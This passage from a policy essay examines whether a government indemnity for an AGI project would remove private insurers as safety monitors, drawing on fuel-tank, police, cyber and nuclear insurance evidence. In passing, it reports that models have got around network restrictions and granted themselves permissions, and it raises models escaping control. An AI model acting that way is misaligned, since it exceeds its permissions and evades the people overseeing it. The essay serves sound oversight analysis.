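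Michigan also had older tanks. In 1990 the median tank there was 14 years old, against 11 in Illinois and 10 in Indiana, so the federal upgrade deadline may have prevented more leaks in Michigan regardless of who was paying for them. The gap with Illinois narrowed in 1996, well before the deadline, and then mostly reversed, which simple catching up would not explain. But among sites still operating in a given year, Michigan's leak rate remained higher than Illinois's after 1995, at 5.78 per 100 sites against 4.48, so some of the improvement could be catching up.

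The study also provides less evidence than its 236,000 tanks suggest, because it compares only one state that changed its policy, Michigan, with two that did not. The margins of error that Yin and colleagues report allow for leaks recorded wrongly, but not for anything else that happened in Michigan in the mid-1990s. They asked other researchers to repeat the work. Nine more states closed their funds to new claims between 1996 and 2007 and could have been studied, but no replication seems to have appeared.

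Even if the result is right, Michigan replaced a public payer with private ones at the same time as it replaced a flat fee with a price that followed risk. A public fund that charged by the age and construction of the tank might have done just as well. In 1991 Congress told the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, to do something similar by charging banks according to risk. So the study is better evidence against flat-rate cover than against public cover.

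The comparison of tanks in Michigan and Illinois helps separate the insurers' contribution from the regulator's, which nobody has done for nuclear plants. State inspectors visited 30 to 40 percent of tanks each year in both states, and Michigan's insurers apparently reduced leaks beyond what the inspections achieved. But they did so mainly by basing premiums on facts reported on a form, such as a tank's age, material and history of leaks. A similar form would leave out most of what matters for safety at a plutonium facility.

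### Prevention and payment

Michigan's private system prevented leaks, but many contaminated sites still needed cleanup, and in 2014 the state created a new public fund. Corp! Magazine's *Michigan Underground Storage Tank Cleanup Fund Signed Into Law*, written by a member of the state's advisory board on the subject, put the number of leak sites awaiting cleanup at about 8,500 and partly blamed the absence of a fund. This backlog does not contradict the study, because it is not a count of new leaks and many of the sites may date from before 1995. It shows that insurers can be good at preventing losses while old damage goes unpaid for.

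In 2007, GAO asked the Environmental Protection Agency to assess whether public or private cover paid for cleanups more promptly. The agency then studied private tank insurance, and EPA (2011) reported several concerns about whether this insurance gave owners the financial assurance the rules intended.

Michigan's new fund repays owners up to $1 million per claim, less a deductible, for leaks reported since December 30, 2014, according to the state's *Submitting an MUSTA cleanup fund claim*. Comparing leak rates before and after that date would test whether leaks increase when public cover replaces private insurance, which is the change that matters for DOE, but nobody seems to have published the comparison.

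### Police departments

Cities pay for most of the harm their police officers do. Small cities often join risk pools, in which many towns insure one another. Mid-sized cities also use pools, though about 30 percent buy commercial insurance, and large cities tend to self-insure, according to the LPE Project, a site on law and political economy. This variation seems to offer another chance to compare insured operators with self-insured ones.

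John Rappaport, a law professor at the University of Chicago, studied insurers of police departments for a *Harvard Law Review* article (2017), which he summarised in *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016). Their coverage is broad, and often includes punitive damages and deliberate acts such as assault. This creates a serious moral hazard, but it also gives insurers a reason to act as private regulators of the police. As part of what they call loss prevention, they press departments to train officers and improve written policies.

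Rappaport's qualitative evidence documents what insurers ask of police departments, which is valuable because few people had studied this. But it does not measure whether officers in insured cities use less unlawful force than they otherwise would.

An insurer's incentive reaches a police officer only if the insurer presses the city, the city presses the department, and the department changes how its officers work. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, the law professor Joanna Schwartz found that cities almost always pay on behalf of officers who lose in court, so the officers do not bear the cost. A department that had to pay might push its officers to behave better, but Schwartz later found that many departments do not pay settlements out of their own budgets either. DOE has a similar gap between the Treasury, which pays for an accident, and the programme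 manager who could have prevented it.

Comparing insured towns with self-insured cities would not settle the question. Large cities have more crime, larger police forces and more lawyers who bring misconduct cases. According to An's *Liability Insurance For Police May Benefit Citizens*, a report for Chicago's public radio station, many small departments have no misconduct claims. A town may have no claims because its officers are excellent or because it has few of them. Some large cities also buy reinsurance against very large judgments, so the self-insured group includes cities with outside insurers.

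Claims could also fall without misconduct falling, for example if training only taught officers to write reports that win in court. An insurer would probably do the most good on excessive force, because the injury is obvious at once and the payout can be large. It has less reason to worry about misconduct that comes to light decades later, when another company may hold the policy.

### Insurers that do not monitor

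Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders sue the people who run a company. For *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers, lawyers and others in this market. They found that insurers examined how well a company was governed when setting the price, but did very little to monitor the company or improve its conduct after selling the policy.

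Part of the explanation is that managers choose the policy that protects them. They want an insurer that will pay their legal costs, and one that asked for changes in the boardroom could lose the business to a competitor that did not. The premium is also small relative to a large company's profits, so a higher price for bad governance has little effect on the company.

Early writers on cyber insurance were hopeful. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* (2006) examined insurers' policies and concluded that the terms already dealt with moral hazard, for instance by linking premiums to how well clients protected themselves. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw a much less favourable lesson from the market's later history.

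One reason they give is that after a break-in, a company's lawyers commonly take charge of the investigation, because anything the investigators write could become evidence in a lawsuit. The lawyers may ask the investigators not to put damaging findings in writing. This protects the client in court, but the insurer may then never learn which precaution failed, so it can't warn its other clients or adjust its prices. Liability is supposed to give the company a reason to take care, but here it keeps the insurer from getting the information it needs to make the company more careful.

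Tank owners could not do this so easily, because the law required them to report a leak within a day. The same issue arises with nuclear workers' exposure records. An operator that is not legally required to keep and share records may avoid keeping them for fear of being sued.

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but doubt that they do so often enough to be relied on. The critics' examples listed by Trout include insurers that charged too little to win market share, failed to coordinate with one another, or encouraged clients to tick boxes that would help in court or to hide information.

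The disagreement is hard to resolve because both sides have mostly collected examples, as Trout admits of his own earlier work. Even accurate lists of insurers' successes and failures don't show how often insurers succeed. A better test is whether the same features recur in one list but not the other.

### When do insurers monitor well?

Monitoring has worked most clearly in car insurance. In Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman's study of electronic tracking, mentioned earlier, drivers who volunteered became about 30 percent safer while monitored. The researchers used the insurer's claims records to separate this improvement from the fact that the volunteers were more careful drivers to begin with.

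The cases differ in ways that help to explain their results.

| Case | Does the insurer see many losses? | Can it check precautions cheaply? | Does the price follow what it finds? | Effect on accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel tanks | Yes | Yes, from age, materials and records | Yes | Fewer leaks in Michigan |
| Drivers who accept tracking | Yes | Yes, electronically | Yes | About 30 percent safer while tracked |
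| Police in small cities | Few in any one town | Policies and training, but not conduct on the street | Partly | Not measured |
| Company directors | Some | Hardly | Partly | No sign of improvement |
| Cyber attacks | Yes | Only in part | Partly | Disputed |

Insurers learn which precautions work when losses are frequent. If tank leaks are common, an insurer soon finds out that old steel tanks leak more than fibreglass ones. Frequent losses are not enough, though. Cyber insurers also have plenty of claims to learn from, but lawyers keep some of the lessons out of the record.

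The insurer also has to be able to check whether the client takes the precaution. It can inspect a tank for a double wall or use software to count how often a driver brakes hard, but finding out whether a board would tolerate fraud is much harder. When insurers can't check, they tend to ask for documents, which clients learn to produce without necessarily taking the precaution. The premium also has to reflect what the insurer finds, and the client has to be the one who pays it. A risk-based premium will have less effect on a police department whose chief never sees it than on a gas station owner who pays it.

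The amount of competition among insurers is a less reliable guide to whether accidents will increase. Trout argues that a monopoly insurer can press unwelcome advice without losing customers. This fits directors' insurance well, but it fits less well with Michigan's tanks, which several companies competed to insure, or with car insurance, which is highly competitive.

The difference may be who benefits from the monitoring. Pricing a tank by its age costs almost nothing, so an insurer doesn't need to recover the expense. A car insurer spends money tracking drivers but keeps the data to itself. Jin and Vasserman estimate that it would monitor fewer drivers if it had to share the data with rivals. Competition discourages monitoring most where monitoring is expensive and other insurers can use the results for free.

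Federal law also required tank owners to be able to pay for leaks, so they could not go without insurance when it was expensive, as a company can with most cyber insurance. Some owners closed instead, and those who did tended to have the worst tanks.

### Rare catastrophes

Trout expects insurers to help most with rare catastrophes that injure outsiders, but nearly all the measured successes involve common losses, where researchers can count accidents. Michigan had well over 1,500 leaks a year before the switch, so a drop of a fifth was easy to detect.

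Severe reactor accidents are too rare to show clearly whether insurers' inspections prevent them. In the invented example in the first section, each plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident each year. Across 95 reactors, that is about one accident every 105 years. If the inspections halved the risk, it would be about one every 210 years. The chance of a century with no accident would be 39 percent without the inspections and 62 percent with them. An accident-free century, which is longer than commercial nuclear power has existed, would be only weak evidence that the inspections worked. It would take dozens of accidents to tell the two cases apart with confidence.

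By the same arithmetic, DOE's contractors would probably have had no catastrophe affecting the public even if the indemnity had doubled a small risk.

There is evidence of moral hazard in at least one public scheme covering rare disasters. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, private insurers withdrew from terrorism cover, and to bring them back the federal government promised to share their losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, calls this a straight subsidy and cites research suggesting that it generated moral hazard. Large attacks are so rare that such research presumably has to study how insurers and their clients behave rather than count attacks.

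Researchers could do something similar for dangerous facilities by counting warning signs, such as failed safety equipment, near misses and overdue repairs. These are common enough to compare across sites with different kinds of cover. They are useful only if they predict disasters, and sometimes they don't. For example, a plant can have few minor injuries but a badly designed emergency system. The count also depends on honest reporting, and an operator with a risk-based premium has a reason to report less.

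## Would an indemnified AGI operator lose an independent monitor?

No insurer today appears to cover AI developers against catastrophe. A government indemnity would therefore not remove any existing inspector, at least for the largest accidents, but it would make one less likely to emerge. It would also remove the developer's own financial exposure. That may matter more at present, because the big developers hold little insurance for AI risks and would have to pay most of a multibillion-dollar judgment themselves.

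### What cover do AI developers hold?

AI developers buy much the same insurance as other technology companies. Trout identifies three types of policy that might cover harm done by an AI system. Errors and omissions insurance could pay if a badly built AI agent, which acts on a user's behalf, put a bug in a customer's software. General liability insurance could pay if AI inside a physical product injured someone, and a few cyber policies might pay if the AI created a security hole. Few of these policies mention AI, so insurers call the cover "silent". Aon, a large insurance broker, estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risks are covered this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story. Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, and brokers expect existing policies to pay for most of the AI failures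 seen so far.

The amounts of cover are small next to what the developers might owe. By October 2025 OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to Insurance Journal (2025), relaying a Financial Times report. One of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower, and all agreed that the cover fell far short of potential claims. Munich Re, a reinsurer, sells a policy with a $50 million limit for errors by AI models. Insurers that specialise in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars.

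Those insurers have something to sell, but Anthropic agrees with them about the gap. In the filing for its initial public offering, published in October 2026, Anthropic warned that even the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also told investors that it might be unable to insure some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies going public routinely list many risks, so the warning is weaker evidence than it sounds. OpenAI's draft filing is still confidential, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*.

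Demand for cover seems to exceed supply. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that nobody sells it. Trout looked for the largest property and liability policies in any industry and found some in the low billions, for airlines and nuclear operators. He doubts that any company's policies total more than $20 billion.

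| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models | Up to $50 million |
| OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks in 2025 | Up to $300 million (disputed) |
| ANI's policy at one nuclear site | $500 million |
| Trout's ceiling for one company's combined insurance | $20 billion |

OpenAI's reported cover of $300 million is not tiny by nuclear standards. It is 60 percent of the $500 million that ANI has at stake per site, and ANI keeps a staff of engineers to protect that stake. The accidents that OpenAI's policies exclude are a bigger problem than the size of the cover.

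### Which AI risks do insurers exclude?

Trout considers it almost certain that developers' existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. If an AI agent attacked a power grid, the insurer could probably refuse to pay. Policies also limit what the insurer will pay for any single error, so with a limit of $5 million per claim, an error that leads to 50 lawsuits costs the insurer at most $5 million.

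Insurers are also preparing to exclude less dramatic harm. According to *The coverage gap* in the newsletter aicentral, Verisk, which writes the standard wording that most American commercial insurers use, published optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. By mid-year insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

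The count overstates how far insurers have withdrawn, because a filing only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI. AIG, one of the largest insurers, told a regulator it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Marsh, the biggest insurance broker, has called AI exclusions a "backward step" and will advise clients to leave insurers that impose them. Insurers may also be treating AI as they treated cyber risk, which they first covered without noticing, then excluded, then covered under separate policies.

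Some insurers already sell separate AI policies, but many are worded in ways that would exclude the accidents people fear most from AGI. Some policies cover only a model that the buyer has declared to the insurer, and only while it serves its declared purpose. They would be unlikely to cover a model that got around network restrictions or gave itself permissions it did not have, and Anthropic discloses that models have done both. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the buyer cannot explain. Anthropic concedes in its filing that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior", so a strict reading of this exclusion might leave out every advanced model.

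Insurers are much keener to cover AI data centres than the harm that the models inside could do to outsiders. Aon describes the data centres as the insurance market's "biggest ever opportunity". Insurers' engineers will probably be checking the cooling and fire doors at AI sites long before insurers examine the dangers posed by the models.

### Are developers turning to their own funds?

According to PYMNTS, OpenAI has discussed insuring itself with investors' money, possibly through a captive (an insurer that it would own). Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for liabilities such as cyber risks, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek summary of the Financial Times report that PYMNTS also covered. Anthropic was already using its own resources to help pay a $1.5 billion settlement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI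 and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

A captive insurer isn't an independent monitor, but a developer that pays for harm out of its own funds has a strong reason to prevent it, as long as the funds last. Trout expected insurance to do much more to correct the incentives of smaller developers, which could not pay a large judgment, than those of the giants, which could. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion when he wrote and now has about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi. It has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so victims could not count on all of the $131 billion being available.

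For example, if a developer with $300 million of insurance lost a $5 billion lawsuit, it would pay $4.7 billion, or 94 percent, itself. With a full government indemnity, neither the developer nor the insurer would pay anything, so the developer would lose this financial reason to be careful and the insurer would lose its reason to inspect.

### Does any insurer audit a developer first?

Some insurers assess an AI model before covering it, often basing the policy on simulation tests of how likely the model is to make errors. The Journal describes this as a "de facto audit" of the technology. Specialist insurers have sold such policies to the major developers, partly because a policy reassures regulators and investors that an outsider has assessed the risk. According to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), underwriters also ask for bias tests, evaluation results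 and model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and limits.

This is much less than ANI does at a power plant. ANI's engineers can enter the plant at any time and can suspend the cover if the owner ignores a serious danger. No insurer appears to have similar rights over an advanced AI developer. A test for errors also gives little information about how well the developer guards a model against theft, or what its agents can reach on the company's own network.

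An insurer that tests only the product a customer will use would also start too late. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system could escape its developer's control or be stolen before the developer sells anything. Companies may also use their best models internally for long periods, unseen by outside regulators, to speed up their own research. An AGI project with no commercial customers might never reach the point where such an insurer would start testing.

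### How could the government indemnify an AGI operator?

The DOE indemnity would not cover an AGI accident, even at a DOE laboratory, because it applies only to nuclear incidents. A DOE contractor might not need the indemnity, though, because DOE normally reimburses contractors for outsiders' claims unless the contractor's managers behaved badly. A contractor that built an AGI system for DOE would therefore bear little of the cost of ordinary accidents, as long as DOE had the money.

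The main existing route to indemnity is Public Law 85-804, a 1958 law that lets defence-related agencies set aside the usual contract rules when doing so would help national defence. Agencies use it to indemnify contractors against risks that are "unusually hazardous or nuclear". The contract has to define the risk, so an agency could in principle name the loss of control over an AI model. It is unclear how narrowly officials would draw that definition. One written around cyberattacks, for instance, might not cover a model that helped someone make a biological weapon.

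The DOE indemnity pays from the first dollar of loss, but the law's standard clause pays only for losses that insurance does not cover, and it leaves the contractor to pay the deductibles on its own policies. If the contractor later cuts its insurance, the government does not make up the difference. An applicant also has to tell the agency what insurance it holds and what more it could buy. A private insurer could therefore still cover the part of a loss paid before the indemnity applies, and keep inspecting the contractor to limit that loss. But an AGI operator could truthfully tell the agency that nobody sells catastrophe cover, and the agency could then indemnify it for nearly everything.

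The clause's exclusion for wilful misconduct or bad faith would change little for outsiders, because the government would still pay their claims. The exclusion applies only to misconduct by the contractor's principal officials, roughly the people who run the company or the site, so an engineer's misconduct would not trigger it. If a chief executive knowingly skipped a safety test and the model then disabled hospitals across a region, the company might lose cover for damage to its own data centre, but the government would still pay the hospitals' claims.

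Congress could also pass a new law, and some people in the AI industry have called for a government liability backstop. Trout proposed in 2024 that government indemnities should cover only the risks that no insurer could, and he has since suggested that the government charge for this cover according to risk. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) questions whether the public should underwrite private technology that doesn't clearly produce a public good. That objection is weaker when the government commissions the system for its own use, which is the situation most like DOE's.

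Proposals for a national AGI project have focused more on speed than on liability. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Its recommendation covered funding, multi-year contracts and priority access to supplies, but not who would pay for harm. Contractors on the original Manhattan Project negotiated their own indemnities. Unless the government sets the terms in advance, the same would probably happen in an AGI project, and the developers with the most bargaining power would get the most generous terms.

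### What would the indemnity take away?

The answer depends on what insurers would otherwise be doing when the project starts.

If insurers still do not cover catastrophe, the indemnity removes only a monitor that might have emerged. Trout thinks a suitable insurer is unlikely to form unless the law requires developers to insure, so this loss may be small. But an indemnity would lower the odds further. ANI spreads its costs over dozens of sites, whereas an insurer of advanced AI would have perhaps five or six large customers. It would lose one of them if a national project absorbed the biggest developer, and all of them if the project merged every developer. Insurers would also have no reason to train people who understand such systems. The lack of insurance could then persist, as it has at DOE's old sites, where the government indemnifies contractors because insurers won't cover the risk,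 and insurers have had little reason to learn how to cover it.

If audited cover exists by then, the indemnity could remove a working monitor, depending on its terms. Trout notes that developers practically need general liability and cyber policies before large companies will do business with them. A developer that kept its commercial customers would therefore keep those policies, and whatever checks came with them, even if the government indemnified its defence work. An operator whose only customer was the government would have no commercial reason to keep them. If its indemnity paid from the first dollar, as DOE's does, it would probably drop the cover. Under the standard defence clause, it would have some reason to keep the cover, because the government would not pay the losses that the dropped insurance would have covered.

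If insurance becomes mandatory, an indemnity could exempt the largest project from a requirement that its smaller rivals must meet. The nuclear industry already works this way, since the NRC's insurance requirement applies to its licensees and not to DOE's contractors. The exemption would matter most under Trout's preferred mandate, which would push the major developers into a specialised mutual for catastrophic risks. The mutual's members would have no way to inspect an exempt government project, even though a disaster there could reduce public trust in all of them.

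This last case is still hypothetical in the United States. Anthropic has pitched a draft federal bill under which independent evaluators would examine developers and report imminent dangers to the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The article does not mention an insurance requirement in the bill.

At present, then, an AGI operator would be in the first position for catastrophes and in a weak version of the second for everyday errors. If the government granted an indemnity now, the public would lose little inspection, but a long indemnity, such as DOE's, which now runs to 2065, might outlast present conditions.

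### Could an insurer monitor AGI at all?

Trout argues that a specialised insurer could assess the risks of advanced AI. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, hopes to sell AI insurance. His main precedent is nuclear power, where insurers covered reactors before any had melted down by modelling how an accident could happen and sending engineers to inspect them. He expects an insurer of advanced AI to do the same.

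He adds a reason unrelated to inspection. The most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger, because more cautious firms hold back. A premium makes such a developer pay every year for a risk it would otherwise ignore, at a price set by someone who does not share its optimism. This argument is fairly strong for a national project, whose leaders would have been chosen partly for believing in it.

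#### The missing loss record

The nuclear precedent shows that insurers will set premiums without a record of losses, but not that those premiums will be accurate. ANI's premiums imply many more large accidents than have happened. ANI can operate with inaccurate premiums because it can refund what it overcharges and because its engineers understand how valves and pumps fail. An insurer of AGI would have to model failures in a system that its own developers admit they can't fully control.

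Insurers also miss risks that nobody has thought to model. Trout himself notes that in the 2010s cyber losses caught several traditional insurers off guard because their ordinary policies turned out to cover them. Terrorism losses surprised insurers in the same way. Insurers usually respond by excluding the risk, which protects them but leaves the client unmonitored, and with AGI the first unexpected loss could also be the largest.

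Trout's 2024 proposal would help a little here. It would make developers strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", which include events that could easily have caused a catastrophe but did not. If developers had to report these near misses to their insurer, the insurer would have many more events to learn from than disasters alone.

#### Systems that change quickly

A nuclear plant keeps much the same design for decades, and ANI reviews planned modifications, but an AI developer may replace its best model several times during a one-year policy. Bloomberg Law advises buyers to check whether their policy covers more capable systems they could deploy before it expires. An insurer could insist on approving each new model, but that would make it a gatekeeper for releases, and its client would press it to hurry.

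Anthropic warns in its filing that if AI starts to speed up the development of new models, the company may not have time to evaluate them properly. Flaws could also pass from one generation of models to the next and be hard to detect. An outside insurer with fewer staff and less access would be worse at evaluating models than the developer, but it might still help by refusing to cover a model that the developer had not had time to test.

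#### Secrecy

An AGI project for national defence would be secret, so its insurer's engineers would need security clearances. That is inconvenient but possible, because DOE's contractors and inspectors already work with clearances. Spreading the risk through reinsurance would be harder. ANI's members passed about a third of each liability policy to reinsurers in 2019. Reinsurers normally want to know what they are covering, and a government would be reluctant to brief a chain of foreign reinsurers even if it cleared a dozen engineers.

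Insurance could also encourage secrecy inside the company. When an insurer writes a developer's answers about its safety practices into the policy, it may later refuse a claim because an answer was wrong. David Sacks, a member of a new White House task force on AI, has suggested that this could give a voluntary industry agreement on safety controls more force. An insurer might also deny executives liability cover over a safety problem that someone had reported internally. That threat could lead executives to fix the problem, but it could also discourage people from reporting it in writing, much as lawyers keep findings out of writing after a cyberattack.

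#### Damage beyond any insurer's capital

Aon's head of cyber risk, Kevin Kalinich, thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. He worries about a fault in a widely used model that sets off thousands of claims at once. By Trout's figures, American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of surplus, which also has to cover hurricanes and car crashes. No insurer could pay for an AI catastrophe of that size, and Trout accepts that nobody can commercially insure against human extinction.

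An insurer that covers only a small part of the damage would still have a reason to prevent the accident, but a much weaker one than society has. Suppose an AGI operator has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and good inspections would halve that chance. The inspections would be worth $500 million a year to the public. An insurer with $20 billion at stake would gain $10 million a year from them, and one with $300 million at stake would gain only $150,000, which is too little to employ one experienced AI researcher.

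Trout replies that insurable and uninsurable catastrophes share some causes, so an insurer that works to prevent the smaller, insurable kind will also make the larger kind less likely. That is plausible for precautions such as keeping agents off the open internet and guarding a model against theft, but less so for a danger that appears only in a system more capable than any the insurer has seen.

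#### Who would pay the inspectors?

Five AI developers paying nuclear premiums would not bring in enough money to fund an insurer's monitoring. ANI keeps a quarter of each premium for engineering, other running costs and profit, which comes to about $22 million a year across 58 sites. At the same rate, five developers would provide less than $2 million a year.

To match ANI's budget, the insurer would have to charge each developer about $17 million a year. Anthropic could easily pay it, since its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. But a premium that small relative to revenue would barely influence a developer's decisions, even if a bad inspection doubled it. An AI insurer would have to rely on setting conditions for cover and threatening to refuse it, and an indemnified operator has nothing to fear from a refusal.

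### Would ANI's reasons for refusing DOE sites apply again?

ANI objected to DOE's sites mostly because of their past. An AGI project would have new buildings and no history of accidents, so it could resemble the new facilities that ANI would still consider. But its insurers would still face some of the same difficulties.

One of ANI's complaints was that some sites mixed military and commercial work. This problem would almost certainly recur with AGI, because the companies best placed to build it for a government also sell AI to the public. If the same model, or two versions of it, served both, an insurer would struggle to tell which use had caused a loss and whether the government's indemnity or the company's policy should pay. AI companies already face a growing number of lawsuits over copyright and over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide.

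Existing models and training data pose a problem roughly like the unmapped contamination at DOE's sites. A project would probably start from an existing model, and a flaw in that model could cause harm years later, under a different policy and owner. Anthropic has warned of the same difficulty, in which flaws pass from one generation of models to the next.

Company mergers already produce disputes of this kind. Many liability policies for technology companies cover claims made while the policy is in force. After a takeover, one policy usually covers the old company's earlier conduct and another covers what happens afterwards. David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, warns in Help Net Security that a claim involving conduct from both periods can end up covered by neither policy. If a government merged several AI developers into one project and indemnified only work under the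 new contract, a claim about a model trained partly before the merger could also go uncovered.

When DOE leased disused facilities to private companies, it generally presumed that its own old material had caused any nuclear incident near that material. A government could make a similar promise about models trained before an AGI project began, and an insurer might then accept the risk of what the project does next. To separate the old risks from the new ones, someone would have to record what each model could do, and what was already wrong with it, on the day the government took over.

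## What could replace the insurer as monitor of an AGI operator?

A government that promises to pay for an AGI operator's accidents can use the same contract to decide who inspects the operator and what powers the inspectors have. Its options include requiring some private insurance that pays out before the indemnity does, having AI developers insure one another, charging the operator a risk-based fee for the indemnity, and sending in inspectors who don't pay claims. This section compares these options using the five questions from the first section and considers whether each would work under secrecy, since a national project would probably classify much of its work.

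### A private first-loss layer

A private insurer could cover the first-loss layer, the part of a loss paid before any other cover or indemnity applies, and the government would pay the rest. The Price-Anderson Act originally worked this way for commercial nuclear plants. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a similar structure for AI catastrophes. It argues that insurers are more willing to enter a market if the government takes the largest losses, and that a government committing to this in advance can ask for something in return, such as security requirements or disclosure.

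The paper takes today's nuclear scheme as its model, with the government paying after the insurers and the industry. But under that scheme, Congress would decide only after an accident whether to provide more money. An indemnified AGI project would have something closer to the 1957 version, in which the government promised in advance to pay up to a fixed amount once private insurance ran out.

Suppose an AGI contract requires $1 billion of cover, and the insurer estimates a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that would use all of it. The expected loss is $10 million a year, so the premium would be about that much before expenses and profit. If the insurer's engineers found that AI agents on the project could reach the open internet, the insurer might add a surcharge of 30 percent, or $3 million a year. It would also have a reason to inspect. If inspections halved the chance of an accident,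 the insurer would save $5 million a year, enough to pay for a small team of engineers. At the 1 in 10,000 odds in the earlier power plant example, it would save only $50,000. Inspection is therefore worth the expense only if the insurer thinks an accident is fairly likely.

The operator pays the surcharge itself only if the contract bars reimbursement. DOE said it would reimburse its contractors' premiums, and an AGI contract on the same terms would pass the extra $3 million to taxpayers. The simplest fix is to reimburse the standard $10 million and make the operator pay anything above that out of its own profit. But $3 million is still very little to a large developer. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in that much about every 24 minutes. The surcharge might matter more to the people running the project if it came out of their bonuses.

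Real insurers would charge far more than $10 million. After talking to some of them, Trout expects catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars to cost about 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit. At those rates a $500 million policy would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, and a 30 percent surcharge would cost the operator $9 million to $15 million. If the premium only matched the expected cost of losing the whole $500 million, the insurer would be expecting that loss once every 10 to 17 years. Much of the price would be a charge for not knowing the odds. This could make the operator more cooperative, because showing the insurer its test results and security records might be the cheapest way to lower the premium. But a government that reimbursed the whole premium would remove that incentive too.

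Trout thinks insurers would probably stop offering cover much past $500 million, so the $1 billion in the example might not be available. A smaller layer could still be useful. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. But an insurer's gain from reducing the risk still depends on the size of the layer and the odds of a loss. At annual odds of 1 in 100, an insurer with $300 million at stake would gain $1.5 million a year from halving the risk, ten times what it would gain at the 1 in 1,000 odds used in the previous section.

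The contract would also have to say which accidents the policy covers. If it let insurers keep their usual exclusions for catastrophes, the policy would pay mainly for everyday errors. Requiring insurers to cover a risk they would rather avoid can lead them to learn about it. According to Trout, insurers put effort into modelling nuclear and terrorism risks after the government pushed them into those markets.

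The insurer's stronger power would be to refuse cover. The government could let the operator train or run its most capable models only while a policy is in force. Suspending the policy would then stop the work, but the indemnity would still protect anyone the project had already harmed. ANI's power to suspend a plant's policy lacks this safeguard.

A government might well refuse to let a private insurer halt a defence programme. It could keep the right to overrule the insurer, provided a named official signed the decision and Congress received a copy. Whoever ignored the insurer's objection would then face some consequences.

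Secrecy would limit the size of the layer more than the quality of the inspection. The government would be unlikely to brief reinsurers, so the layer could be only as large as a few cleared insurers were willing to hold without reinsurance.

### A mutual of developers

Trout prefers a design in which the developers would insure one another. Congress would require the few frontier developers to carry roughly $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes. The law would bar captive insurers, forbid the usual exclusions and accept only insurers with a high rating for financial strength, so that the industry could not press its insurer to charge too little.

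No ordinary insurer would sell this cover, so somebody would have to create one that would. Trout would encourage the developers to form a mutual and, if they didn't, have the government set up a joint underwriting association, which makes ordinary insurers share a risk they would rather avoid. The developers should prefer the mutual, because it would return its surpluses to them and an association would charge them much more.

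Trout finds that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting as effective private regulators involve mutuals. He argues that mutuals work well because their members benefit from the safety research the mutual pays for, can put pressure on one another, and know the business well enough to recognise a misleading account of it. Developers could also lend engineers to the mutual, which would help with the shortage of expertise outside the companies. As a precedent he cites NEIL, the power companies' mutual, which requires its members to join the inspection body INPO.

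The members' incentive to inspect one another depends on how many there are. Suppose five developers of equal size agree to share any loss of up to $2 billion. After an accident each pays $400 million, whichever of them caused it. If one member has a 1 in 100 chance of such an accident each year and inspections halve it, each of the other four saves $2 million a year on average, or $8 million between them, so they would want those inspections even if that member did not.

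If a national project merged all five developers, the mutual would have only one member and become a captive insurer, which Trout's mandate would prohibit. No outside party would save money by inspecting the project, and neither would the project itself if the government reimbursed its losses.

If the project absorbed only one developer, the other four would still have a reason to inspect it but no right to enter. The project's managers would be reluctant to show their work to engineers on loan from rival companies, and the government would be reluctant to give those engineers security clearances. Peer inspection depends on trust among companies that know one another's business, and secrecy would make that trust hard to maintain.

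A government could try to preserve some peer monitoring. DOE's contractors are often joint ventures, as MCS was, and an AGI project could take the same form, with each parent company covering part of the first-loss layer with its own money. This would give the parents some reason to watch one another. But they would also share the profits and all lose if the work stopped, so they would probably inspect one another less strictly than competitors would. The government could instead have the companies that supply the project's chips and computing pay a share of any loss. They have the money to do so, but they know more about data centres than about the dangers of the models running in them.

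Even a mutual with five members might be too lenient, because each company knows that it will be inspected too. It would also spread risk poorly. Developers use similar methods, so an unforeseen flaw could cause losses at several members in the same year, when each was counting on the others to help pay.

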